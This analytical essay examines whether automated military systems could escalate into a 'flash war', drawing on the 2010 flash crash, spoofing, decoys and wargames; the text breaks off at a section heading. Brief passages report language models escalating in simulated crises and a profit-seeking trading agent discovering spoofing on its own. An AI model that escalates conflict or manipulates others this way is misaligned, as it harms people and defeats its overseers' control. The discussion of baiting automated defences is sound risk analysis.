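The Israeli Harpy and Harop drones use a program instead of a pilot to decide whether to attack. They search for radar signals, determine whether the radar is friendly, and dive onto it if it isn't. Suppose several of them approach an air-defence battery operating in automatic mode. The battery uses its radar to shoot at the first drone, the radar signal attracts the others, and the battery has to shoot at them too. The exchange would meet all three conditions, though it would stop when one side ran out of drones, interceptors or radars.

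These weapons exist, but evidence for the full loop is limited. Israeli drones destroyed Russian-made air defences in Syria in May 2019, and one report cited by Scientific American identified the drones as Harops. It is unclear whether the defences were firing automatically. Israel has also supplied Harpy drones to South Korea and India, among others, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, published in September 2026.

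Electronic warfare can produce a much faster loop. A jammer drowns out an enemy radio by transmitting on the same frequency, and an adaptive jammer searches for the signal again when the radio changes frequency. If an adaptive radio needs five milliseconds to detect the interference and switch, and the jammer needs another five to find it, the two can complete 100 rounds in a second, which is too fast for an operator to approve each change. The usual result is a lost radio link, with no further damage unless another system reacts to the loss.

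In the F/A-18 shootdown, radio interference created a false missile track, and a system in automatic mode launched a real interceptor at it. Hawley does not attribute the interference to an enemy jammer, but a jammer could in principle have a similar effect. The case for adaptive jamming otherwise rests on how the technology works, because armed forces keep their jammers' behaviour secret and outsiders have nothing like the audit trail that economists used for the 2010 crash.

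Cyber defence also runs largely without people. A security program can block an address or isolate an infected computer within seconds, but only inside the defender's own network. The attacker's software may react by trying another address, which the defence then blocks, creating a loop between the opposing programs. Much of the disruption, though, may come from defenders cutting off their own computers.

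Serious damage to both sides would require defences that counterattack automatically, as in the 2015 Defense One scenario. Governments disclose little about what their cyber forces automate, so outsiders cannot tell whether any such defences are in use.

### Drones, fighters and satellites

The Lowy Institute article reports that both sides in Ukraine are rapidly deploying drones and interceptors with autonomous AI, but gives no details. The slower attack drones leave people time to act. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes to cover 30 kilometres, so an operator can usually choose the target and launch an interceptor, even if software guides the interceptor's last few seconds of flight. According to a speaker in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire*, some Russian drones pass data and video to one another and back to Russia, where an operator can control them. Destroying one of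 these drones with an interceptor does not make the others attack.

Losing control of even a single machine can be dangerous. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes an American naval test in which a drone boat was out of human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The coast guard had to rescue the tug's captain. The incident resembles the Knight Capital failure more than the 2010 flash crash because no opposing system was involved.

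Two AI-flown fighters in a dogfight would meet every condition, because each would automatically react to the other's last turn. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run simulated dogfights between AI programs and experienced pilots. The Lowy Institute article notes that Paul Scharre credits the programs with "superhuman capability". But skill against a human pilot in a simulator is not evidence of how two fielded programs would behave against each other. The dogfight would also end once one aircraft was destroyed or left.

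Military satellites are among the slower systems. Most change orbit on commands from the ground, and controllers usually have time to check a manoeuvre and cancel it. Missile defence in space would be much faster, but like Patriot it would mainly hit incoming warheads rather than the systems that launched them.

### Software that chooses targets

Target-selection software can speed up a war without meeting any of the three conditions. The American Maven Smart System analyses data from many sources to help people find targets. According to the Lowy Institute article, Maven makes targeting decisions ten times faster with no loss of judgement, but the article offers no test to support this. Whatever the true figure, the system normally waits for a person to approve the strike.

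Human approval of a target may mean little. Hehir, who argues for binding rules on autonomous weapons, writes that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" checking a target. She also cites the claim by the United States and Israel that they hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds.

The rate alone is not evidence that anyone rushed, since many people can check targets at once and planners may have chosen some before the war. Fifty officers working in parallel around the clock would each have 72 minutes per target. At 1,000 strikes an hour, which Hehir says the United States reportedly wants to reach, they would each have three minutes per target. They could still refuse a strike, but as the software proposes more targets, an army needs more officers to seriously consider whether to refuse each one.

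## Could the same feedback run between opposing military systems?

If two automated forces answer each other without waiting for a person, the loop gain determines whether the exchange grows or dies out. Suppose side A answers every action by side B with one *a* times as large, and B answers A's actions with ones *b* times as large. The loop gain is then *G* = *a* × *b*. If such a round takes *c* seconds and people need *T* seconds to step in, there is time for *T*/*c* rounds. By then the disturbance has changed by a factor of

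*G*^(*T*/*c*).

The gain can exceed 1 even if neither side wants to escalate. If each side intends to respond in exact proportion but overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20 per cent, then *a* and *b* are both 1.2 and *G* is 1.44. After ten rounds, the actions are 38 times as large as the first.

### The booksellers at machine speed

In the price war over *The Making of a Fly*, the seller profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price and bordeebook charged 1.27059 times profnath's, so the gain per round, *G*, was about 1.268. The biologist Michael Eisen writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that a researcher in his lab found two new copies for sale, the cheaper one at $1,730,045.91. The other must have cost about $2.2 million under bordeebook's rule. Ten rounds at that gain raise $2.2 million to $23.7 million, and the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April,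 according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

Someone at profnath then noticed and cut the price to $106.23. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* reports that Bordeebook's program automatically followed, to $134.97. One person could end the spiral by changing one price because the other program also followed prices down. But the rules still multiplied the price by 1.268 each round, so if both programs had kept to them, the price would have returned to its peak after about 51 more rounds. That would take about seven weeks at one round a day, or less than a minute at one round a second.

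The table shows how much a disturbance changes in 30 seconds, for different gains and speeds.

| Loop gain | One round every 10 seconds | One round a second | Ten rounds a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | × 0.73 | × 0.04 | almost zero |
| 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.05 | × 1.16 | × 4.3 | × 2.3 million |
| 1.268 (the booksellers) | × 2.0 | × 1,250 | × 10^31 |

Faster rounds make an exchange escalate sooner if the gain is above 1 and die out sooner if it is below 1. With one round a second, the booksellers' gain multiplies a disturbance by about 1,250 before anyone steps in, while a gain of 0.9 shrinks it to four per cent of its original size. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts, because the gain between any two real forces is unknown.

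Automation can shorten the human delay as well as the rounds. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that autonomous systems could speed up conventional war, but adds that software that interprets a cluttered battlefield could give leaders more time. If such software cut the delay from 30 seconds to ten, the booksellers' gain would multiply a disturbance by 11 instead of 1,250. If it halved the delay while other software halved the length of each round, the disturbance would grow by the same factor as before.

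### What holds growth back

No force could make an attack 10^31 times larger. The formula assumes that the multipliers stay the same whatever the size of the attack, but in a real clash they would change.

Many systems respond only to events above a threshold. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade by autonomous vessels that fire on any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. Outside that line the multiplier is zero, so a stray drone 50 kilometres away triggers no response. Sacks considers the arrangement most stable when the vessels behave predictably and the other side knows where the line is. But the same rule makes the multiplier jump once something crosses the line, so a system that has never escalated in small incidents may still do so in a bigger one.

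Ammunition also runs out. Suppose sides A and B have 100 missiles each and automatically answer every salvo with twice as many. A launches one by mistake. B answers with 2, A with 4, B with 8, A with 16, B with 32 and A with 64. B should now fire 128 but has only 58 left, and A answers those with its last 15. The exchange ends after eight answers, but only because both sides have fired everything they had.

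Distance slows the exchange, and can prevent it if one side's weapons cannot reach the other. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second needs 100 seconds to cover 100 kilometres. If the other side answers only after the missile hits, each strike takes at least that long, and people have time to intervene. If a radar detects the launch and triggers the answer immediately, the flight time no longer slows the exchange. Jamming and cyber-attacks take almost no time to reach their targets.

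Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind as a sign that governments are willing to automate retaliation. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing the system. But as they describe it, MonsterMind detects and blocks cyber-attacks, which would not by itself cause escalating feedback.

States set these multipliers themselves when they decide what to automate. Horowitz (2026) tentatively expects nuclear-armed states to automate more dangerously the less confident they are that they could strike back after a nuclear attack. If he is right, the states with the most reason to fear a sudden attack would also be the most likely to build a fast feedback loop.

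### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, used similar mathematics in the 1930s to describe arms races. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' armaments, his equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Each side arms faster the more weapons the other has (*k* and *l*) and more slowly the more its own weapons cost it (*α* and *β*). The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances that would make each side arm even if the other had no weapons.

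The race settles down if *kl* is less than *αβ*, and otherwise runs away. Dividing *kl* by *αβ* gives (*k*/*α*) × (*l*/*β*), which is the loop gain again. The ratio *k*/*α* is the number of weapons A eventually adds for each extra one that B has, so it corresponds to *a*.

The grievance terms add a steady push that the simpler model lacks. Let *α* = *β* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10. If neither side reacts to the other, each ends up with 10 weapons. If *k* and *l* are 0.5, each ends up with 20. If they are 0.9, each ends up with 100, although the gain is only 0.81. A loop with a gain below 1 can therefore amplify a steady push tenfold, even though a single shock would die out. In 2010 the steady push was the fund's program, which kept selling. In a military crisis it might be a stream of reconnaissance drones that continually set off the other side's defences.

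Richardson's equations describe years of government spending, so they are not evidence about clashes that last seconds. But Richardson said they showed what people would do if they did not stop to think, which fits an automatic system better than a government.

### Matching the parts

The formula treats each side as a single number, but the 2010 crash depended on particular kinds of trader. The table lists the nearest military equivalent of each part. These matches are analogies, and no experiment supports them.

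| In the market | Nearest military equivalent | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Each side's estimate of the threat | Poorly |
| Sell order | An attack, or something that sensors mistake for one | Partly |
| Liquidity | Interceptors and other reserve capacity | Well for running out, badly for recovery |
| Market makers' inventory limits | The stock level at which a force changes its behaviour | Only if it then attacks |
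| Hot-potato trading | Units that treat each other's reactions as new evidence | Partly |
| Fundamental buyers | None | Not at all |

Trading algorithms react to a common price, but two hostile forces each estimate the threat from different sensors, and neither can see the other's estimate. An action that the enemy doesn't detect triggers no response, so the military loop is easier to break. It is also harder to predict, because the enemy may respond to something that never happened.

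A sell order and an attack both use up the other side's capacity. But an order to sell 100 contracts is unambiguous, while a radar signal could come from an attack, an exercise or a fault. The mutual fund also presumably wanted to move the price as little as possible, whereas an attacker usually wants a large effect.

Liquidity has the closest military equivalent, which is a stock of interceptors. Suppose a base has 40 interceptors and fires two at each incoming missile, and the enemy sends five missiles a minute. The defence uses ten interceptors a minute, so it can stop every missile for four minutes before it runs out and the rest get through. As in the simulated markets, the defence looks healthy until shortly before it fails. But traders can replace offers within seconds, while a battery needs time to reload and a country may need months or years to build more interceptors.

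A market maker at its limit can become dangerous because it stops buying and starts selling. A battery that runs out of interceptors stops firing, which doesn't by itself escalate anything. The comparison works only if the commander or the software switches to attack when stocks run low. If the base in the example had orders to strike the enemy's launchers once it was down to ten interceptors, it would do so after three minutes. Until then it would have hit only incoming missiles, and the enemy would have had no warning of the change.

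Hot-potato trading misled the fund's program because it raised volume without bringing in new buyers. A similar error can occur in a network of air-defence batteries. Suppose the odds against an attack are 10,000 to 1, and each independent radar report makes an attack ten times as likely. One report reduces the odds to 1,000 to 1 against, and five make them 10 to 1 in favour. If four of the five batteries are only reacting to the first one's alarm, the correct odds are still 1,000 to 1 against, but software that counts all five reports as independent will calculate 10 to 1 in favour. The network can avoid this mistake if each report is labelled with its original source. Unlike hot-potato trading, this happens within one force, and it raises that force's multiplier.

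Low prices attracted the fundamental buyers who ended the 2010 crash, but a weakened enemy invites further attacks. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary published by the American research institute RAND, Burgess Laird warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might attack during a lull, even if the other side had reduced its fire to signal restraint or make room for talks.

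Both governments usually lose by a clash and so have reasons to end it, but one that stops firing benefits only if the enemy stops too. A buyer in a falling market, by contrast, profits without the seller's cooperation. Political leaders are slower than the weapons, just as fundamental traders were slower than the fast programs. Military conflict therefore has rough equivalents of the processes that deepen a crash, but no equivalent of the buying that reverses it.

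### RAND's wargame

The best-known attempt to play out such a conflict is a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran at RAND and described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance China, which has become the dominant power in East Asia. All four countries have autonomous weapons and AI. Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team asked whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at the same speed.

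Fukuda summarised the moves for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2020. The United States opened with a cyber-attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. American and Japanese ships then held an exercise near the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

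China next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, on the advice of its AI. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. They responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China launched a full missile attack on the fleet, the fleet withdrew beyond missile range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking the Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

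RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong says that the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. Fukuda instead blames a machine decision that the other side could not interpret, along with the belief that attacking unmanned craft carried little risk, and does not trace any particular move to speed.

Two of the moves also fit poorly with a runaway loop. China did not respond to the exercise, so the multiplier at that step was zero. The sinking of the submarine came after Japan and the United States had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable. According to Fukuda, people made most of the decisions on their side, so a loop could run no faster than those people decided.

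The game is more informative about unmanned weapons. In RAND's analysis, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, since losing a machine gives less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, as with China's submarine. The American and Japanese approach was safer, but it left China to choose when to escalate. Unmanned craft also seem to have made the first attacks easier, because China could sink a cargo ship or shoot down an aircraft without killing anyone. In the model's terms, unmanned craft may weaken each response but make the initial disturbance more common.

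This was a single game, so it can't show how often the same scenario would escalate if replayed. RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. The autonomous weapons were also fictional, so the outcome partly reflects assumptions about how they would behave.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames meant to test a hypothesis should resemble scientific experiments, with controlled variables and many repetitions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* comes closer to this standard. In early 2023, its researchers ran crisis games as a randomised trial with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. They varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI, so the trial tested how people handle uncertainty about a rival's AI, not how opposing AI systems would interact.

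Stanford's institute for human-centred AI mentions a 2021 study in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Automation here seems to mean that computers ran more of the game, which is different from giving the players automated weapons. Designers may also rely more on computers for games about very large wars, in which nuclear use is more likely anyway.

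### Simulations without people

A limited search found no agent-based model in which two automated forces react to each other at machine speed. Armed forces may have secret models. The published simulations each leave out part of the feedback loop.

Automating both sides of a wargame is an old idea. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) describes a RAND system in which computer models could replace any or all of the players. The system dealt with the strategy of worldwide conventional and nuclear war, where the important decisions take hours or days. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues added fully autonomous combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop game to learn how well such vehicles would fight. They did not study how one side's reactions might set off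 the other's.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment with eight simulated nations by Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). The nations acted in turns, and each run used one language model for all eight, either GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 or an early version of GPT-4 without the usual later training. The programs responded to each other without human approval, but turns have no duration, so the experiment could not show what happens when one side is faster. It also could not show how two different models would interact. The researchers scored the severity of the nations' actions but did not measure the size of each response relative to the action before it, so the scores give no estimate of the loop gain.

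The evidence on whether language models are more aggressive than people is mixed. Hammond and colleagues cite further studies in which models often responded more aggressively than people in military simulations and made inconsistent decisions in crises. But in an exercise reported in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), GPT-4 acted more cautiously than a group of people when each played an American crisis committee managing the same clash in the Taiwan Strait. People played China in both versions, so this exercise did not test two machines against each other either.

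More recent studies have set newer language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. According to War on the Rocks, a preprint by Payne suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, may make models prone to escalate. If so, the multiplier could change every time a developer retrains a model, and tests of an earlier version would be a poor guide to how the retrained one behaves.

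An armed force could measure its own factor in the loop gain, *a*, without the enemy's help by feeding simulated attacks of different sizes into its own system and recording how strongly the system responds. It would still have to guess *b*, but an upper limit would be enough. If B never answers with more than twice what it receives, A can keep the gain below 1 by always answering with less than half of what it receives. RAND recommends that planners evaluate the escalatory potential of new systems, and this would be one way to do it. However, a government under attack may not accept a defence that always hits back with less than half the force.

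## Can an enemy set off automated defences on purpose?

A loop between two automated forces needs an initial disturbance, which an enemy can provide by baiting. Baiting means deliberately presenting a system with signals that trigger its automatic response. The closest market parallel is spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel.

### What Navinder Sarao did

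Sarao traded E-minis from west London. His main program placed a block of about five large sell orders a little above the lowest price on offer. When the market moved, the program moved the block with it, usually within half a second, so the orders stayed just out of reach of buyers. Other traders saw what looked like a crowd of sellers, and some of them lowered their prices. Sarao then bought at the lower price, often to replace contracts he had sold earlier for more.

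According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao switched this program on about 3,650 times and made at least $9.7 million from it. A second program kept his fake orders at or near the best price from being filled. Whenever another trader joined the queue at the same price, the program added one contract to Sarao's order, which moved the order to the back of the queue. He also placed orders by hand for 2,000 contracts, the most the exchange allowed, and cancelled most of them within two seconds. He made about $12.9 million in total from spoofing.

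On 6 May 2010 Sarao used the main program about 14 times, and its orders made up over 20 per cent of all offers to sell while it was on. One run lasted from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time, according to the criminal complaint quoted by Themis Trading. Treasury & Risk (2015) reports that the orders in that run were worth about $200 million and that the program changed or replaced them 19,000 times before he cancelled them. The steepest part of the crash began a minute or two later.

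American prosecutors charged Sarao in February 2015, and British police arrested him that April. After fighting extradition, he pleaded guilty on 9 November 2016 to two of the 22 counts, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing, Greenberg Traurig (2016) reports. The spoofing count concerns orders he placed in March 2014. In the criminal case he also admitted heavy spoofing on the day of the crash, but not that it caused the crash. In a civil case he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book and creating artificial prices that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

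### Did he cause the crash?

In the complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, prosecutors claimed only that Sarao contributed to an imbalance that was one of the causes of the crash. His $200 million in orders came to about a twentieth of the mutual fund's $4.1 billion, and the fund actually sold its contracts.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond, to a depth of ten prices on each side. In the hour before the crash, offers to sell piled up, but only well away from the best price. On the days they sampled, imbalances that deep in the book had almost no effect on later prices. They therefore think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and they find the regulators' account of the fund's order sufficient to explain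 it. They cannot rule out that some programs withdrew from the market in response to the deeper orders, because nobody outside the trading firms has seen the code.

The regulators' silence about spoofing in 2010 is not evidence for or against it. James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, told Treasury & Risk that the investigators had the entire order book but did not look for spoofing.

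Sarao could have made millions from such orders even if they barely moved prices. His $9.7 million over 3,650 uses comes to about $2,650 each time. The smallest price change in the E-mini is worth $12.50 a contract, so a gain of one such step on about 210 contracts would earn that much. In the worst minutes of the crash, the price fell by more than 200 steps. Sarao could therefore have been right that his orders moved the price slightly, and Aldrich and his co-authors could also have been right that the effect was far too small to cause a crash.

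The effect of distant orders may vary between markets. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a model on bitcoin and ether trading on the Coinbase exchange and found that an order's distance from the best price matters a great deal. By their estimate, 31 per cent of large orders could have spoofed the market. This figure measures how exposed the market is and does not imply that the traders who placed those orders were spoofing.

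### Traders who learn can be fooled

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) uses an agent-based model to find out why spoofing works. Each simulated trader gets an imprecise estimate of what a share is worth. Some traders use only that estimate, while others, the learners, also study recent orders to work out which prices other traders are likely to accept.

Suppose a learner is considering a bid of $100. The recent record contains six signs that such a bid would succeed and four bids of $100 or more that found no seller, so the learner estimates its chances at 6 in 10. A spoofer then adds five fake bids at that level. They find no seller because the spoofer keeps them just behind the best real bid and cancels them before they can trade. The learner now calculates its chances as 6 in 15, or 40 per cent, so it bids more than $100.

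In the simulations, the spoofer kept a fake order for 200 shares in place, while everyone else traded one share at a time. Prices rose in every market with learners, though only by a few hundredths of a per cent, and they rose more with 28 traders than with 65. When most traders were learners, the effect kept growing for much of the session, because each learner's higher bid seemed to confirm what the others believed. When learners were in the minority, the other traders gradually corrected the price.

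Traders who ignore the order book cannot be fooled by it, but they also miss the information it contains. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the model in a paper of the same title and compared the traders' total gains with the most they could have gained. They let traders switch strategies until nobody could do better by switching again. The table shows two of their markets with 28 traders. Where there were several stable outcomes, it shows the one with the most learners.

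| Market | Spoofer? | Share who learn from orders | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, learning not allowed | No | 0% | 92% |
| Calm | No | 98% | 99% |
| Calm | Yes | 78% | 98% |
| More volatile | No | 58% | 98% |
| More volatile | Yes | 0% | 91% |

In the calm market spoofing did little harm, and traders were still much better off than if none of them had used the order book. In the more volatile one, the only stable outcome with a spoofer was that everybody stopped learning, and most of the loss came from that. (The same market could also settle without learners when there was no spoofer, so the spoofer removed the better of two outcomes.)

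In the smaller markets, learners together lost an average of 184 units when a spoofer was active, while the other traders gained 19. In a separate test, spoofing for a tenth of the session raised a spoofer's profit only from 201.8 to 206.1. The two tests are not directly comparable, but spoofing seems to destroy much more value than the spoofer gains. That limits its appeal to a trader, but it would not deter an enemy who wants to cause damage.

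Manipulation can also arise without anyone planning it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a learning program, whose only goal was to maximise profit, discovered spoofing by itself once it could place and cancel orders. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, argue that learning algorithms can manipulate an order book unintentionally, and that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange favour this. A military program trained to win simulated battles might discover baiting in the same way, though it seems no one has published a test for this.

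### Defences against spoofing

Wang and colleagues tested an exchange that hides the best one, two or four prices on each side of the order book. A spoofer then has to place fake orders further from the best prices and cannot see how many real orders are ahead of them. This greatly reduced the effect of spoofing, but it also hid useful information from honest traders. In the most volatile of the three markets tested, about 60 per cent or more of traders learned from the order book when it was fully visible, but none did when the exchange hid four prices. The benefit of hiding prices outweighed the harm only in markets with moderate shocks. Spoofers could try to uncover the hidden prices with small test orders, but they needed many attempts and risked having those orders executed.

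The learners can also protect themselves by ignoring orders at the second- or third-best price, where fake ones are likely to be. This cost them little when nobody was spoofing, but a spoofer who knows which price they ignore can use another one.

Liquidity also makes spoofing less effective. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied how many real offers a market maker kept in the order book. When there were plenty, spoofing earned much less and did less damage, and the spoofers began to behave like ordinary traders. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) found that bigger fake orders did more harm to traders who watch the order book, up to a limit.

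### False news

A manipulator can also move prices by spreading false news instead of placing deceptive orders. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, had bet that shares in the technology company Emulex would fall. He emailed Internet Wire, a press release distributor where he used to work, a fake release saying that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that regulators were investigating the company and that it was revising its earnings. News organisations repeated the claims the next morning, and the shares fell by almost $61 in 16 minutes, according to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*. Investors lost $110 million and Jakob made more than $240,000, as the SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) records. A judge later sentenced him to 44 months in prison.

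Most of the sellers in 2000 were probably people. By 2013 many trading programs processed news automatically. On 23 April that year, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost about one per cent of its value, more than $130 billion, within minutes. It recovered within a few more minutes, once the agency and the White House denied the story. Commentators blamed programs that react to headlines, although people were reading the same tweet. A group that supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility, and its aim was apparently publicity.

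The automated reaction was faster in both directions. A denial could reverse it because the programs had only sold shares, which they or others could buy back. Replays by Wang and Saxena suggest that more recent language models would still fall for some hoaxes of this kind.

### Decoys

Armed forces have baited one another's air defences for decades. A radar has to transmit to guide a missile, and transmitting gives away its position. On 9 June 1982, three days after Israel invaded Lebanon, Israeli drones flew over the Bekaa Valley and Syrian crews mistook them for attacking jets. The crews switched on their radars and fired, which exposed their batteries' positions and used up some of their missiles. Israeli forces then attacked and, by the usual count, destroyed 17 of the valley's 19 batteries that day.

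The United States did much the same on the first night of the 1991 war against Iraq. Drones and gliding decoys headed for Baghdad, and when Iraqi crews turned on their radars, aircraft were waiting with radar-seeking missiles.

In Ukraine, Russia more often sets off air defences to use up their ammunition. It mixes decoys, some without a warhead, into its waves of attack drones. A decoy may cost a few thousand dollars and a Patriot interceptor costs about four million, so Ukraine loses from the exchange even when it hits everything.

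These cases show that bait works, but they are weak evidence about automation because Syrian and Iraqi crews decided to fire, as they had been trained to do. An automatic system would react more predictably, which presumably makes it easier to bait. But it would not panic, and its owner could reprogram every battery after the first trick. Armed forces rarely publish tests that would show whether these advantages outweigh the predictability.

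### Four aims

| Aim of the bait | Example | Was a war already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a defence | Bekaa Valley, 1982; Iraq, 1991 | Yes |
| Exhaust it | Decoy drones over Ukraine | Yes |
| Make it hit the wrong target | Alleged over Syria, 2018 | Yes |
| Make it start a fight that its owner gets blamed for | No well-documented case with automated defences | No |

In 2018, Syrian air defences mistakenly shot down a Russian reconnaissance plane during an Israeli air raid, killing all 15 people on board. Although Syria had fired the missile, the dispute that followed was between Russia and Israel. Russia accused the Israeli pilots of using its plane as cover, which Israel denied.

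The first three aims make sense for someone who is already fighting or about to start. The baiter wants the defence to react and then fail, and has no use for an exchange that keeps growing. Only the fourth aim could produce a flash war. The motive for it is at least as old as 1931, when Japanese officers blew up a piece of their own railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese, and used the explosion as a pretext for seizing Manchuria. Those officers had to fake an attack, but a government that baits an automatic defence could get a real one, with radar recordings of the other side firing first.

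A flash war is by definition one that neither side chose, so a government that provokes a war because it wants one has not started a flash war. Deliberate provocation could still lead to one in two ways. A government may want only an incident, perhaps to embarrass a rival, and then lose control of what follows, or a third party may set off the defences.

### Provocation by a third party

Suppose country C wants A and B to fight, and sends an unmarked drone towards one of A's warships in waters where B's forces operate. The ship's guns shoot down the drone, but this doesn't affect B, so no loop begins. C succeeds only if A's automatic response hits B.

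This makes cyberspace the most likely setting. C can attack A through computers it has taken over in B. If A's defences only block the attack, B may not notice. If they strike back at the apparent source, they damage B, whose own defences may then retaliate. A and B could each then point to a real attack by the other, and proving that C started it could take far longer than the fighting.

If the loop gain is above 1, one successful provocation is enough to start an escalation that keeps growing. If it is below 1, C can keep provoking both sides, and the effects can add up, as they do in Richardson's equations.

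### The price of ignoring bait

The obvious remedy is to make the system harder to trigger. In an invented example, a defence scores each contact by how much it resembles an attack and responds when the score exceeds a set threshold. Harmless contacts score 0 on average, baits 3 and real attacks 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In a tense month there are 10,000 harmless contacts, 20 baits and 10 real attacks.

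| Threshold | Responses to harmless contacts | Responses to bait | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 228 | 16.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5 |

Raising the threshold for responding from 2 to 3 prevents about 221 mistaken responses and lets through 1.4 more attacks, which is worthwhile unless a missed attack is more than about 160 times as bad as a mistaken response. Raising it from 3 to 4 prevents only 20 more mistakes and lets through another 3.4 attacks, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about six times as bad. The first increase prevents many mistakes while missing few attacks because harmless contacts look very different from attacks. Baits are harder to screen out because they are built to look like attacks. If a bait were a perfect copy, the defence would ignore the same share of attacks as of baits.

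Iraqi crews faced this choice in 1991. After the first nights, many of them kept their radars off or fired without guidance. That protected them from radar-seeking missiles but meant they seldom hit anything.

The right threshold depends on what the response does. A low threshold suits defences that hit only incoming objects, because a ship that ignores a real missile may sink, while one that shoots at a decoy wastes a missile. A counterattack on another country needs a much higher threshold, because a mistaken one could start a war.

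With an automatic counterattack, though, even a high threshold gives little protection against a patient enemy, who needs to trigger it only once. At a threshold of 4, each bait in the example has a 16 per cent chance of working, and if the scores are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of 20 will work. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the owner would have to raise the threshold to about 5.8, and the system would then miss 96 per cent of real attacks.

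## Does hostile intent make interacting systems more or less stable?

Automated forces are not necessarily less stable than automated markets, even though enemies want to harm each other and traders mostly don't. Two hostile governments may both badly want to avoid a war, while few of the traders in the 2010 flash crash had much reason to care whether the whole market crashed.

### Who gains by ending the fall

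The buyers who end a crash are trying to profit, and they don't have to care about the market or trust the sellers. Other traders profit as the price falls, but those who sold borrowed shares eventually have to buy them back.

A military breakdown has the opposite effect on an enemy's incentives, because the worse it is, the more the enemy gains by exploiting it. Suppose that destroying an air base is worth 6 units to a country, but the base's defences would inflict losses worth 10, so attacking would leave the country 4 units worse off. If a software fault disables half the defences and halves the losses, the country gains 1 by attacking. If all the defences fail, it gains 6. Other countries may want to stop the fighting, but they can't make a quick profit by doing so, and diplomacy takes far longer than a trade.

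This argument leaves out retaliation. If the country expects to lose 20 units when the enemy retaliates, attacking is a mistake even when every battery has failed. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* cites the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued that the threat of mutual destruction gives both powers every reason to make accidental war less likely. So a malfunction encourages an attack only from an enemy that would attack if it expected low enough losses.

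Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons will create a strong incentive to strike first, because they combine several advantages for the attacker. Uncrewed weapons spare the attacker's soldiers, small ones cost little, and a swarm is hard to stop because it comes from many directions at once. They acknowledge that the smallest drones carry only a few hundred grams, enough to kill a leader or wreck an antenna but not to disarm a country. Even so, a force that expects a first strike is more likely to mistake an accident for the start of one.

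### Systems that seldom meet

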